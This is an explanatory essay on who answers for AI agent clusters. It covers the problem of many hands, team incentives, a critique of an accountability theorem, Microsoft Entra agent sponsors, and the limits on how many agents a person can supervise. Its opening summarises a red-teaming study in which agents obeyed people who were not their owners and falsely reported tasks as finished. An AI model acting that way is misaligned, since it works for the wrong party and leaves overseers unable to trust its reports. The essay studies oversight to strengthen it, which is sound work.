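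*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents that had human owners from the start. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing the agents, often by trying to make them misbehave, and the paper reports eleven cases. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. Some said they had finished tasks when they hadn't, so an investigator couldn't rely on their accounts. A company had trained the model, an owner had configured the agent, and a third person might have given the order. Shapira and colleagues consider it unresolved who should answer for the resulting harm, although they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

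### The problem of many hands

This difficulty is older than AI agents. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each official on what that person did and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, because that person may have had little to do with the decision, and because "I take full responsibility" can become a ritual that has no consequences for the leader. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats an official who objected in the same way as one who pushed the policy through.

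This is a good way to divide blame, but it needs an inquiry, which can only begin after the harm. The refund shop also needs someone to check the policy text before the weekend.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. The software had errors, and the manufacturer had tested it poorly and left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had. The error messages were so cryptic and frequent that operators got used to overriding them. Each person could truthfully point to someone else's mistake, and Nissenbaum worried that in such cases nobody would answer for the harm. She also warned that people use the computer itself as a scapegoat.

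Both problems are worse with an agent cluster. The people involved may include the model's developers, the engineers who configured the agents, the author of the policy text and the supervisor on duty. The agents also make their own decisions, which makes them more tempting to blame than a radiation machine was.

One of Nissenbaum's remedies was strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Naming a DRI works similarly inside a firm. This doesn't settle who acted wrongly, but everybody knows beforehand who will have to find out what happened and explain it.

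### Why people who share a loss take too little care

Economists reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can count how much they load together in a day, but not how much each man contributed. Either man can therefore slack off and leave the other to bear part of the loss.

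Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to have someone specialise in watching the team. But this monitor might slack off too, so she keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. She also needs the power to change who is on the team. They saw the owner of a traditional firm as roughly this kind of monitor.

Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why sharing causes trouble even when everyone's share is fair. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the share that each of *n* people gets of every extra dollar the team earns. For everyone to make the right amount of effort, each person would have to gain the whole dollar:

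*s*ᵢ = 1 for every person *i*

But if the team divides the dollar among its members, their shares must add up to one:

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1

Both can be true only in a team of one. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who can absorb the difference, for example by keeping everyone's pay for themselves when the team misses its target.

The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose a precaution costs $3,000 and prevents a $10,000 loss that five people would share equally. Each would save $2,000 if someone took the precaution, but anyone who paid for it alone would end up $1,000 worse off. So nobody pays, and together they lose $10,000. A single owner who bears the whole loss would pay for the precaution and end up $7,000 better off.

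The five could also split the bill, each paying $600 and gaining $1,400 overall. This works well if they all know about the risk and trust each other to pay. It works badly when the precaution is attention, because five people can't easily divide the job of noticing that a policy text is out of date, and it is hard to prove afterwards who should have noticed.

The free riders in this example are the people around the refund cluster, such as the engineers, the policy writer and the finance staff. Making one of them the owner gives that person a strong reason to have the agents tested, though it doesn't change the agents' incentives.

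A real DRI bears only part of the firm's loss. Suppose the failure would cost the shop $10,000 and the head of customer service $1,000 of her bonus. If the precaution means giving up a holiday worth $3,000 to her, she won't take the precaution. She would need to bear at least 30% of the loss for her share to match the value of the holiday.

But if the shop pays for the precaution, she can make the right choice with a much smaller stake. If her bonus falls by a tenth of both what she spends and what the shop loses, the precaution costs her $300 and saves her $1,000, so she approves it. The size of her stake matters less than whether she bears the same share of costs and losses. If the shop punished her for failures but ignored her spending, she might spend $30,000 of its money to prevent a $10,000 loss. If it rewarded her only for cutting costs, she would take too few precautions.

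The comparison with an owner also fails if the DRI has no power. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor can replace a bad worker. A DRI who can't order a test, cut an agent's permissions or halt the cluster bears losses as an owner would, but has no way to prevent them.

### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that when people work with sufficiently autonomous agents, there may be no legitimate way to divide responsibility among individuals. If that is correct, it seems to be a problem for firms that give one person all the responsibility.

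They model a "human-agent collective", which consists of people, AI agents, and a network of arrows showing whose output can influence whom. The important structure is a loop that includes at least one person and one agent. For example, a diagnostic system might inform a treatment system, which advises a doctor, whose response goes back to the diagnostic system.

Each agent gets four autonomy scores, two of which matter for the theorem. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that would remain if one knew the supervisor's beliefs. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, so scores of 0.8 and 0.75 give 0.6. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the agents in these loops.

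The model makes three main assumptions. Each agent's behaviour mixes following human wishes with following its own policy. Anyone who can affect an outcome can also foresee it to some degree, and vice versa. Each loop settles into one stable pattern, so its members don't keep provoking each other into more extreme behaviour.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division of responsibility:

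- **Attributability:** only someone whose actions affected the outcome can bear a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The proof starts with an outcome that only the members of a loop can affect. Under attributability, nobody else can bear any responsibility for it. Each member depends on at least one agent that it can't fully predict, so the proof puts each member's foresight at 1 − Λ or less. Foreseeability then limits each share to the same amount. If the smallest loop has *n* members, the most they can bear between them is *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is out of reach whenever

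Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold is called the "accountability horizon". In one invented example, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents. The smallest loop has three members, which puts the threshold at about 0.667. Λ is 0.621, so each member can bear up to 37.9% of the responsibility. Together they can bear about 114%, which is enough to cover all of it. If Λ rises to 0.7, each can bear only 30%, and a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. Audits don't help unless they also make the agents less autonomous. The threshold doesn't apply to a system with no loop of people and agents, however autonomous its agents are.

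The most serious gap in the argument concerns foresight. The proof limits how much a member's information reveals about the outcome, then wrongly treats this as a limit on how probable the member can judge the outcome to be. Someone who knows that a weighted coin lands heads 99% of the time can be 99% sure of heads without any information about the particular toss. Similarly, a DRI may have no idea how an agent reasons but still know that it mishandles a few claims every day. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit omits that term.

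The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop has one, because an outsider's action doesn't change the rules the members follow. But it can change the inputs to those rules. A manager outside the loop who halves a trading agent's credit limit will change its trades without rewriting its software.

The paper's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold is weaker still. It requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, a condition the paper takes from a legal doctrine about causes instead of deriving it from the model. Simulations on 3,000 randomly generated collectives show that the formulas agree with each other, as the paper acknowledges, but provide no evidence about real firms.

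Even if the theorem were sound, it would rule out DRIs for almost any work, not only for agents whose autonomy is above the threshold. The foreseeability axiom allows one person to bear all the responsibility only if she foresaw the outcome with certainty. Hardly any manager could meet that standard, with or without agents. Scott Forstall, for example, couldn't have been certain that users would find Apple Maps full of errors.

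Staying below the threshold wouldn't help much either, because the model lets agents bear responsibility. If the trading loop contained one person and two agents, the person could take at most 37.9% of the responsibility, and the agents would have to take the rest. This wouldn't suit a firm that wants somebody to bear consequences, because most of the responsibility would not belong to a person.

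Tibebu and Shemtaga consider naming one human overseer, but say this breaks the attributability and foreseeability axioms if the overseer had no effect on the outcome. A DRI who can test, restrict and stop the agents usually does have an effect. Where she doesn't, a firm can still hold her accountable for the result, much as the law often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. Her accountability is a duty that came with the job, and it doesn't imply that she caused the failure. Whether it is fair to punish someone who lacked control is a separate question.

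Under the theorem, the shop is exempt if no employee is involved with the refund cluster, because there is then no loop of people and agents. If a supervisor reads an agent's decisions and sends back corrections, the two form a loop with a threshold of only 0.5. A firm could pass this test by removing its supervisor, so the test is a poor guide to who should answer for the agents.

### Should two people share the role?

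The most practical reason to share ownership is that the necessary knowledge is split between people. The head of customer service knows what the shop owes its customers but probably can't find a fault in an agent's configuration, while the technical owner can find the fault but shouldn't decide who deserves a refund. A lone owner may also be on holiday when the agents fail, and she has a reason to hide bad news if she will take all the blame.

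Courts already handle shared responsibility through joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several parties that caused an indivisible harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this as a precedent for assigning responsibility to coalitions, though they leave the details to a later paper.

Two owners are also less likely than five to neglect the $3,000 precaution. If they share the $10,000 loss equally, the precaution would save each of them $5,000, so either would pay for it if she knew that the other wouldn't. But each would prefer the other to pay. If the other owner does nothing with probability *q*, paying costs $3,000 and not paying costs $5,000 × *q* on average, so an owner is indifferent when *q* is 0.6. If both reason like this and can't coordinate, they both do nothing 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

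The firm could make each of them bear the full $10,000. This cuts *q* to 0.3 and the chance that both do nothing to 9%, but both now pay for the same precaution 49% of the time. Most colleagues would talk to each other and agree that one will check the policy text and the other the payment limits, so that each task has a single owner.

Dividing duties by subject in this way is sensible, and GitLab already does it with its product and engineering managers, but some decisions fall under both subjects. If the payment agent starts sending some refunds twice on a Friday evening, the technical owner might want to halt the cluster until Monday. The head of customer service might accept some double payments to avoid a weekend's backlog of angry customers. Both positions are reasonable, but if the shop requires the two to agree, the cluster keeps sending double refunds while they argue.

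The shop could let either of them stop the agents, but let only the head of customer service restart them. That suits refunds, where a pause usually does less damage than an error, though it might not suit a hospital. The two would still share the work and the duty to raise problems, but one of them would make the final decision and answer for the result.

Giving one person the final say is harder when the agents belong to different companies. If a shop's payment agent deals with a bank's fraud-checking agent, the shop's DRI has no authority over the bank's system. Each company then needs its own DRI, and their contract has to state who pays when the two agents fail together.

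## How do firms attach a named person to a group of agents?

A shop that has chosen its DRI for refunds still has to make sure people can find her. Someone who notices a strange payment may know only the name of the software account that sent it. A firm can link that account to a person by recording the person's name in the directory that holds its employees' accounts, in a separate register, or in both.

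Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a well-documented example of the directory approach. Entra is Microsoft's service for managing logins and permissions, and Agent ID gives an AI agent its own account there, called an agent identity. Microsoft requires every agent identity to have at least one sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it. The sponsor is the closest thing in Entra to a DRI, although the sponsor and the DRI can be different people at almost every stage of the agent's lifecycle.

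### Creation

Suppose Pete, an engineer at the refund shop, builds the three refund agents from a blueprint he has created, a reusable template that sets how agents sign in and what they may do at first. In Entra, the blueprint and each agent are supposed to have a sponsor. If Pete doesn't name one, Microsoft makes him the sponsor. Administrators of the agent system are exempt from this default so that they don't become responsible for everybody's agents. If an automated service creates the agents without a user, the service has to supply a sponsor's name.

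The default sponsor matters more as agents become easier to create. Simform, a consultancy that sells help with Microsoft's tools, reports that since July 2026 every new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, has received an identity as soon as someone creates it. A draft that nobody has reviewed therefore already has a sponsor, usually the person who made it. Simform found no documented setting that lets a company choose a different default sponsor.

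Any user can also create a blueprint if an administrator leaves the relevant setting on, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Plans to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* called the plan to turn the setting on by default "a terrible idea", arguing that agents need people who know what they are doing.

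A default sponsor is better than an empty field. Pete would be a good person to call about a failed login, and he can say who asked for the agents. But he may not know that he is the sponsor, he can't decide whether to reopen 300 rejected claims, and his bonus probably doesn't depend on refunds. Entra checks that a sponsor is named, which is much easier than checking that the sponsor is the right person for the role.

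Pete could name Joan, the head of customer service, as the agents' sponsor when he creates them, or add her later. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes searching for a person, selecting them and clicking "Add", but it includes no step where the new sponsor accepts, so the shop would have to ask Joan itself whether she agrees.

An agent can also have too many sponsors. Microsoft allows up to 100, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group gets a sponsor's powers. Groups are practical because somebody has to be able to stop the agent when a sponsor is on holiday, but a group of 40 sponsors brings back the problem of many hands. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) says that administrators should be able to ask "who is responsible for this agent?" and get a fast, reliable answer,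 but a list of 40 names isn't much use to someone looking for a DRI.

### What each role can do

Entra has two other roles. The owner is a technical administrator, much like the technical owner in the refund example. The manager is the person to whom the agent reports in the company's hierarchy. Both are optional. Microsoft divides the powers roughly as follows, with one later change that the table includes:

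| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agent need one? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can hold the role? | People and some groups | People and software accounts | People |
| Change the agent's settings and credentials | No | Yes | No |
| Request access for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its user account |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn it back on | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it | Yes, but recoverably | Yes, permanently if needed | No |

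An agent's manager has the least power. The manager can see the agent among the accounts that report to them and request more access for it, but can't stop it.

In the later change, Microsoft stopped letting sponsors re-enable agents they had disabled. Sponsors must now ask an owner or administrator to do it, as Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) recorded in September. This is a sensible precaution if someone has disabled an agent because of a suspected break-in, since a sponsor may not be able to tell whether the agent is safe again.

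This arrangement doesn't suit the refund shop well, because Joan ought to decide when refunds resume. If Pete is the owner, only he can restart the agents, and he can do so without consulting her. The shop could make Joan an owner too, but then she could also change the agents' credentials, which she doesn't need to do. It would be simpler to leave the switch with Pete and adopt a written rule that he uses it only with Joan's approval.

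The power to stop an agent can also have gaps. Microsoft warns that if the sponsor is a group whose membership updates automatically, a membership change may take up to 24 hours to take effect. A supervisor who joins the weekend team on Friday afternoon might therefore be unable to halt the cluster that night. The shop would do better to name its weekend supervisors individually and have each try the switch before a shift.

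### The blueprint and the agents made from it

Entra records the sponsors of blueprints and agents separately, so Joan could sponsor the blueprint while Pete still sponsors the three agents. A blueprint's sponsor answers for a whole type of agent, including agents that don't exist yet, whereas an agent's sponsor answers only for that agent.

A change to the blueprint can also alter an agent without any action by its sponsor. Under one setting Microsoft describes, agents automatically inherit every permission that their blueprint is allowed to pass on, including any that an administrator adds later. Microsoft recommends starting with a short, explicit list instead. With the broader setting, Joan might approve a payment agent in March and find that it has gained permissions by June, while she is still responsible for it.

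Disabling an agent stops that agent, while disabling a blueprint blocks all the agents made from it and prevents anyone from making more. Disabling the blueprint would be a quick way to halt the refund cluster, but it would also halt payroll if the payroll team had used the same blueprint. Some blueprints serve several companies, and Entra Diff notes that disabling one of these everywhere can make agents fail at the other companies.

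Entra has no object that represents a cluster. It has blueprints, agents and two supporting kinds of account, so the directory may not show that three agents work on the same refunds. The shop could approximate a cluster by giving the three agents their own blueprint and making Joan the sponsor of the blueprint and every agent. Microsoft also lets companies grant access to each agent directly, so the blueprint could carry only the permissions all three need, and the shop could give only the third agent access to the payment system.

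Agents under development may not have separate identities. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each gets its own only when someone publishes it. If one of five test agents reads a file it shouldn't, the sign-in log will show which project the agent belongs to, but not which agent it was.

### When the sponsor leaves

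If Joan takes a job elsewhere, it is unclear whether her sponsorship passes to someone else automatically. Microsoft says in its overview of agent governance that sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager, so that somebody is always accountable. But in its instructions for lifecycle workflows, the automated routines that run when an employee moves or leaves, Microsoft lists "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator selects. This suggests that the transfer doesn't always happen automatically.

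Simform concludes that the transfer happens only if someone has set up the workflow and the directory records the person's manager. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March to reconcile accounts and leaves in September. Her own boss left in June, so her manager field is blank. Her account closes, but the agent keeps running with a former employee as its sponsor.

Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns instead that agents without these workflows "silently transfer" to the manager, and nobody receives an alert. The new sponsor then doesn't know about the job, whereas Simform describes a case where the sponsor has gone. A company can find out which happens in its own directory by closing a test account that sponsors a harmless agent, but it needs the workflow in either case.

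Managers often take over the projects of people who leave, and Joan's boss could do the same with the refund agents if she briefed him and he had time to ask questions. If he doesn't know about the agents, he has no reason to think of stopping them, even though he has the power to. The shop named a DRI so that someone would take care before a failure, and he can't do that if he first learns of the role from an angry customer. The shop could treat an inherited sponsorship as temporary and disable the agents unless he accepts it or finds someone else within, say, two weeks.

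Microsoft has been adding tools for attaching named people to agents. At a question-and-answer session in May, a Microsoft employee said that companies could require sponsors or owners to review their agents periodically, but that the reviews were manual (Microsoft, 2026). Entra Diff has since listed a preview of policies that can prompt someone to reconfirm an agent at intervals, require a minimum number of sponsors, and act against agents that still don't comply after a grace period.

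Expiring access offers some protection in the meantime. A company can give an agent access to a system through an "access package" with an end date. Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the date approaches, and the sponsor can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. This is a good way to stop neglected agents, but it could also halt refunds if the new sponsor of a busy refund cluster ignores an email.

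### Retirement

Someone also has to remove agents the firm no longer needs. Simform points out that an abandoned draft in Copilot Studio keeps its identity until someone deletes it, and that no role has this job by default. Each identity counts towards a limit on objects in the company's directory, which is 50,000 for some companies and 300,000 for those that have verified their web domain. A company that reaches the limit can't create more agents, and may first learn of the problem when an employee complains that the tool is broken.

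Microsoft's default inactivity policy, also in preview, would clear up many of these. As Entra Diff describes it, the policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Since owners are optional, administrators can choose a fallback recipient for the notices. The policy won't catch an active agent whose sponsor has left, such as the finance manager's reconciliation agent, which could run every night for years.

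An agent can also be left only partly retired if the wrong account is turned off. Some agents have a user account as well as an agent identity, so that they can have a mailbox or appear in Teams, Microsoft's chat application. If only the user account is turned off, the agent stops answering messages and looks retired to colleagues, but its identity can still work and keep its permissions. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, checks for agents in this state.

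### Recording who owns the outcome

An Entra record shows who sponsors an account, but firms need another document to set out which decisions the agents may make and what counts as a good result.

One option is a decision-rights register, a list of the decisions that AI systems may make and the people who answer for them. The consultant Coney recommends one to investment firms in *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, because a general AI policy can require human oversight without naming who provides it. Coney argues that if someone asks whether anybody checked a figure in an investment memo, or a regulator asks how the firm reached a decision, the firm has to show that a named person owned the decision and that a record of it exists.

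Each row of such a register should be a decision or a result, not a tool. In TechRadar's *Before you roll out more AI, answer this*, an executive at the automation company Zapier observes that ownership often defaults to whoever launched the pilot or manages the tool, and argues that this stops working once AI affects customers or revenue. In the article's example, a system ranks sales opportunities and creates follow-up tasks. The vice president of sales owns the revenue, and the head of sales operations owns the system's performance and the quality of its data. A document sets out what they may decide and whom to call when the output looks wrong.

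The executive also advises firms to record whether the AI's output is information, a recommendation that people normally accept, or an automatic action. Teams tend to drift from information towards automatic action as they get used to a system. If nobody records the change, a person may still think they are advising on refunds that the agent has already paid.

Other schemes divide the human work into more roles. In SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), an executive at AvePoint, which sells governance software, proposes naming someone to four roles for every agent. An owner answers for the agent's purpose, a reviewer regularly reads its output, an approver signs off on risky actions, and an escalation lead can shut it down. He says an agent without all four is configured but not governed. The checklist is useful, but a small firm with 50 agents would need to fill 200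 roles, and the same few people would hold most of them.

An escalation path must also specify who may act before the right person can be reached. For agents that misbehave without threatening security, Microsoft advises administrators to contact the owners first and to stop the agent only if it is doing active harm. The owners know what else would break if the agent stopped. Contacting them first makes sense when a report generator is running slowly. But a payment agent that sends money twice is already doing harm, so the person on duty should stop it and then phone the owners.

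Finally, the firm needs logs that connect an action to a person. Alexander Feick, of the security company eSentire, says in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* that for any piece of work, the firm should be able to find who or what started it, what evidence the agent relied on, which tools it used, what it changed and which checks it passed. Entra's logs supply only part of this. They cover sign-ins and changes to accounts, so they could show that the second refund agent was active on Saturday, but the shop has to log for itself which version of the refund policy the agent applied.

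Even the sign-in log can identify an agent only if that agent has its own account. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that 43% of organisations had agents using shared or generic service accounts and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. It adds that most organisations couldn't clearly distinguish their agents' actions from those of people. If the refund agent signs in as Joan, the log will wrongly attribute its payments to her.

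### A sample record for the refund cluster

There seem to be few public examples of a firm naming a DRI for a particular group of agents. Company handbooks and engineering posts from 2026 rarely go beyond general rules like GitLab's. Firms may keep these records private, or may not have written them. The imaginary shop's record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The shop pays valid refunds correctly within two days |
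| DRI | Joan Hadley, head of customer service. Accepted the role on 5 October 2026 |
| Her powers | Order tests, cut permissions, halt the cluster, spend up to $5,000 on repairs |
| Technical owner | Pete Novak, payments engineer |
| Agents | Claim reader, refund decider and payment sender, all from the "Refunds" blueprint |
| Entra sponsors | Joan, plus each weekend supervisor by name so that they can stop the agents |
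| Agents may do alone | Accept or reject claims, pay up to $100 |
| A person must approve | Any payment over $100 |
| Policy text | The legal team tells Pete about every change. He updates the text and runs 20 test claims before the change takes effect |
| Oversight | The supervisor on duty reads 50 decisions a day |
| Warning signs | Twice the usual rate of rejections, or any double payment |
| Escalation | The supervisor halts the cluster and phones Joan, then the operations director if she doesn't answer within 30 minutes |
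| Restart | Pete, after Joan approves in writing |
| Log for each claim | Agent, policy version, evidence, decision, amount, and the name of anyone who approved it |
| If Joan leaves | The operations director appoints a successor before her last day, or Pete disables the agents |
| Review | Joan reconfirms every entry each quarter and decides whether to keep the cluster |

The row about policy text would have done the most to prevent the 300 wrongful refusals. When the shop extended its return period to 60 days, the legal team would have had to tell Pete, and a test using a claim from day 45 would have failed if he had missed the change. If the legal team and Pete had both forgotten, the doubled rejection rate should have alerted the supervisor on Saturday.

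The row for sponsors shows why the shop needs this register as well as Entra. Supervisors must be sponsors to use the off switch, so Entra lists several people with that title. Only the register identifies Joan as the one who answers for refunds.

A register can go out of date as easily as a refund policy. Joan's quarterly review should therefore also compare the register with the sponsors in Entra and check that everyone on either list still works at the firm.

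### How many agents lack an accountable person?

Survey results vary widely, partly because the questions differ and partly because most of the surveys come from companies with something to sell. In the most relevant survey, the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security reports that 28% said security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, 18% said business or product owners, and 15% weren't sure. The article doesn't mention whether a company paid for the survey.

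The 15% doesn't measure how many agents lack an owner, because someone may well be responsible without the respondent knowing it, and the same share of respondents said their organisations had no agents in production. The other respondents' answers are more informative. Over half named a technical department, and fewer than a fifth named the business side, where Microsoft's guidance would put the sponsor. These answers name departments rather than individuals, so they don't identify a DRI.

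Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025. According to ITPro, a third said they had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI, though their firms may still have had someone responsible. ITPro cites as support a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, which found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. The match between the two figures is a coincidence, since a firm could have a DRI for every agent without a chief AI officer, or a chief AI officer without any DRIs for its agents.

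Newer surveys have the same difficulty. In a survey by the news site VentureBeat, summarised by Enterprise DNA, 17% said no role was formally accountable for AI across the company, and 32% said the lack of a single accountable owner was their main barrier to governing it. The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* reports a survey of 3,900 employees by Ivanti, a seller of IT-management software, in which 85% said each agent had an owner but only 42% said ownership was clear. If that second-hand account is right, many firms have named an owner without settling what ownership means, as one would expect from a default like Entra's.

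The most alarming survey figures measure AI strategy and governance more broadly, and a company could fall short on either and still know exactly who answers for work its agents do, such as refunds. DBusiness' *86% of All Enterprises Lack a Clear AI Strategy* reports on a survey of more than 500 senior executives by HFS Research and Altimetrik, an IT services company. It says the other 14% have a documented AI strategy with clear goals. HFS Research's *AI Transformation* (2026) sets a higher bar, describing the same 14% as having a coherent strategy and redesigned accountability to match. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders and found that 21% reported a mature system for governing agents.

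IBM, which also sells AI systems, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds said they had to answer for AI systems that they couldn't realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. Filling in more sponsor fields wouldn't help these executives, because they already have the responsibility.

None of these surveys checked whether each of a firm's agents had a sponsor who still worked there and knew about the role. A company that uses Entra could do this itself, because Microsoft lets any employee with an ordinary account view the list of agents and their sponsors. The hard part is asking each sponsor whether they knew about the role.

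## How many agents can one person answer for?

A sponsor who knows about the role may still have too many agents to look after, since a firm can assign her 500 agents as easily as five. A person's span of control is the number of subordinates, human or automated, that she directs. With agents, it depends on how many she can start, how many she can attend to while they work, and how much of their output she can check.

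### Starting agents

Starting agents is easy, and some coding tools now create sub-agents on their own, so a developer who starts one agent may end up with several. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared how Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code worked with and without this ability.

Office workers can do much the same with low-code tools, which let people build software with little programming. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. They found that low-code tools had allowed some companies to create thousands of agents without comparable controls, and that the people deploying them struggled to oversee each one. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have a reason to stress the problem, though nobody seems to think that a shortage of agents is holding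 firms back.

### Attending to agents

Roboticists have studied the second limit for more than 20 years. They call the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once the "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

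fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. The fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can handle, is 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7. While the first agent runs, the person can spend five minutes on each of the other six before the first needs her again, so seven agents take up all her time.

One person should be able to answer for more agents when the agents are more capable. Olsen and Goodrich describe an early experiment by the roboticist Jacob Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while steering a robot. They solved many more problems when the robot handled more of the driving, and the robot did slightly better too. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect tolerance to study how a robot's autonomy and its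 controls together determine how much time its operator has for other robots.

But a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can leave a slow robot alone for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time if someone first writes its instructions in formal logic, which might take more time than it saves. An agent that needs a two-hour briefing before each day's work has the same drawback.

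### What waiting and switching cost

The formula assumes that a person notices at once when an agent needs her and that no two agents need her at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, relaxed these assumptions for drones. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't realised that it has a problem. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

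fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the earlier example waits five minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from seven to 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two 30-minute sessions, one busier than the other. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out in the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed a problem, which accounted for 72% of all delay in the busier session, far more than queues did.

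The smallest drop, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and a dashboard for agents could have the same effect. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

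Switching between agents also takes time, because the person has to remember what each was doing. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure switching time separately. If it took three minutes, each visit in the example would last eight minutes instead of five, and the fan-out would be 4.75 even with no waiting. With the five-minute wait included, it would be about 3.3. She also needs some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and the original seven agents would keep her busy all of the time.

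She may also misjudge how long she can leave an agent alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. It found that the two most common fan-out formulas overestimate, and that the error should grow with the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability. If a manager checks every 15 minutes on agents that can work alone for 30, she can handle only four. If she comes back to one after 45 minutes, it has been stuck or doing bad work for 15.

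### Does the formula fit office work?

The best comparison so far comes from software developers who run several coding agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. The most anyone had run in their usual setup was eight, though one also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The developers reported forgetting what they had told an agent to do, and discovering that agents had been waiting for them to answer questions they hadn't seen.

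The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, logs each session and shows which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 other developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, in 20-minute coding tasks. Without the tool, the developers ran an average of 2.31 agents at their busiest moment. With it, they ran 3.25 and completed 63% more tickets (small, defined tasks) per minute. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, and they didn't have to review code, so these results don't establish how many agents they could vouch for.

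These numbers are close to what the formula gives once it includes waiting and switching. The match may be partly a coincidence, because nobody measured the agents' neglect times, and an agent that can work for a whole day would allow a much higher fan-out.

A drone that waits over enemy territory may be lost, but a half-finished report can usually wait. If delay does little harm, a manager of office agents can let them queue and take on more of them. However, the formula treats the robots as identical and independent. In an agent cluster, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, so leaving the first alone for an hour may spoil the whole cluster's work.

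Deciding what counts as working "acceptably" is harder. Olsen and Goodrich's simplest robot stops when it hits a tree, so its operator can see that it needs help. They warn that other failures are less obvious, since a robot can race towards its target while heading into a dead end. The refund agents with the outdated policy failed in this less obvious way, processing claims at full speed all weekend. Anyone who measured their neglect time by the number of claims processed would have thought they could run for days, but measured by correct decisions, it ended when the shop changed its return period.

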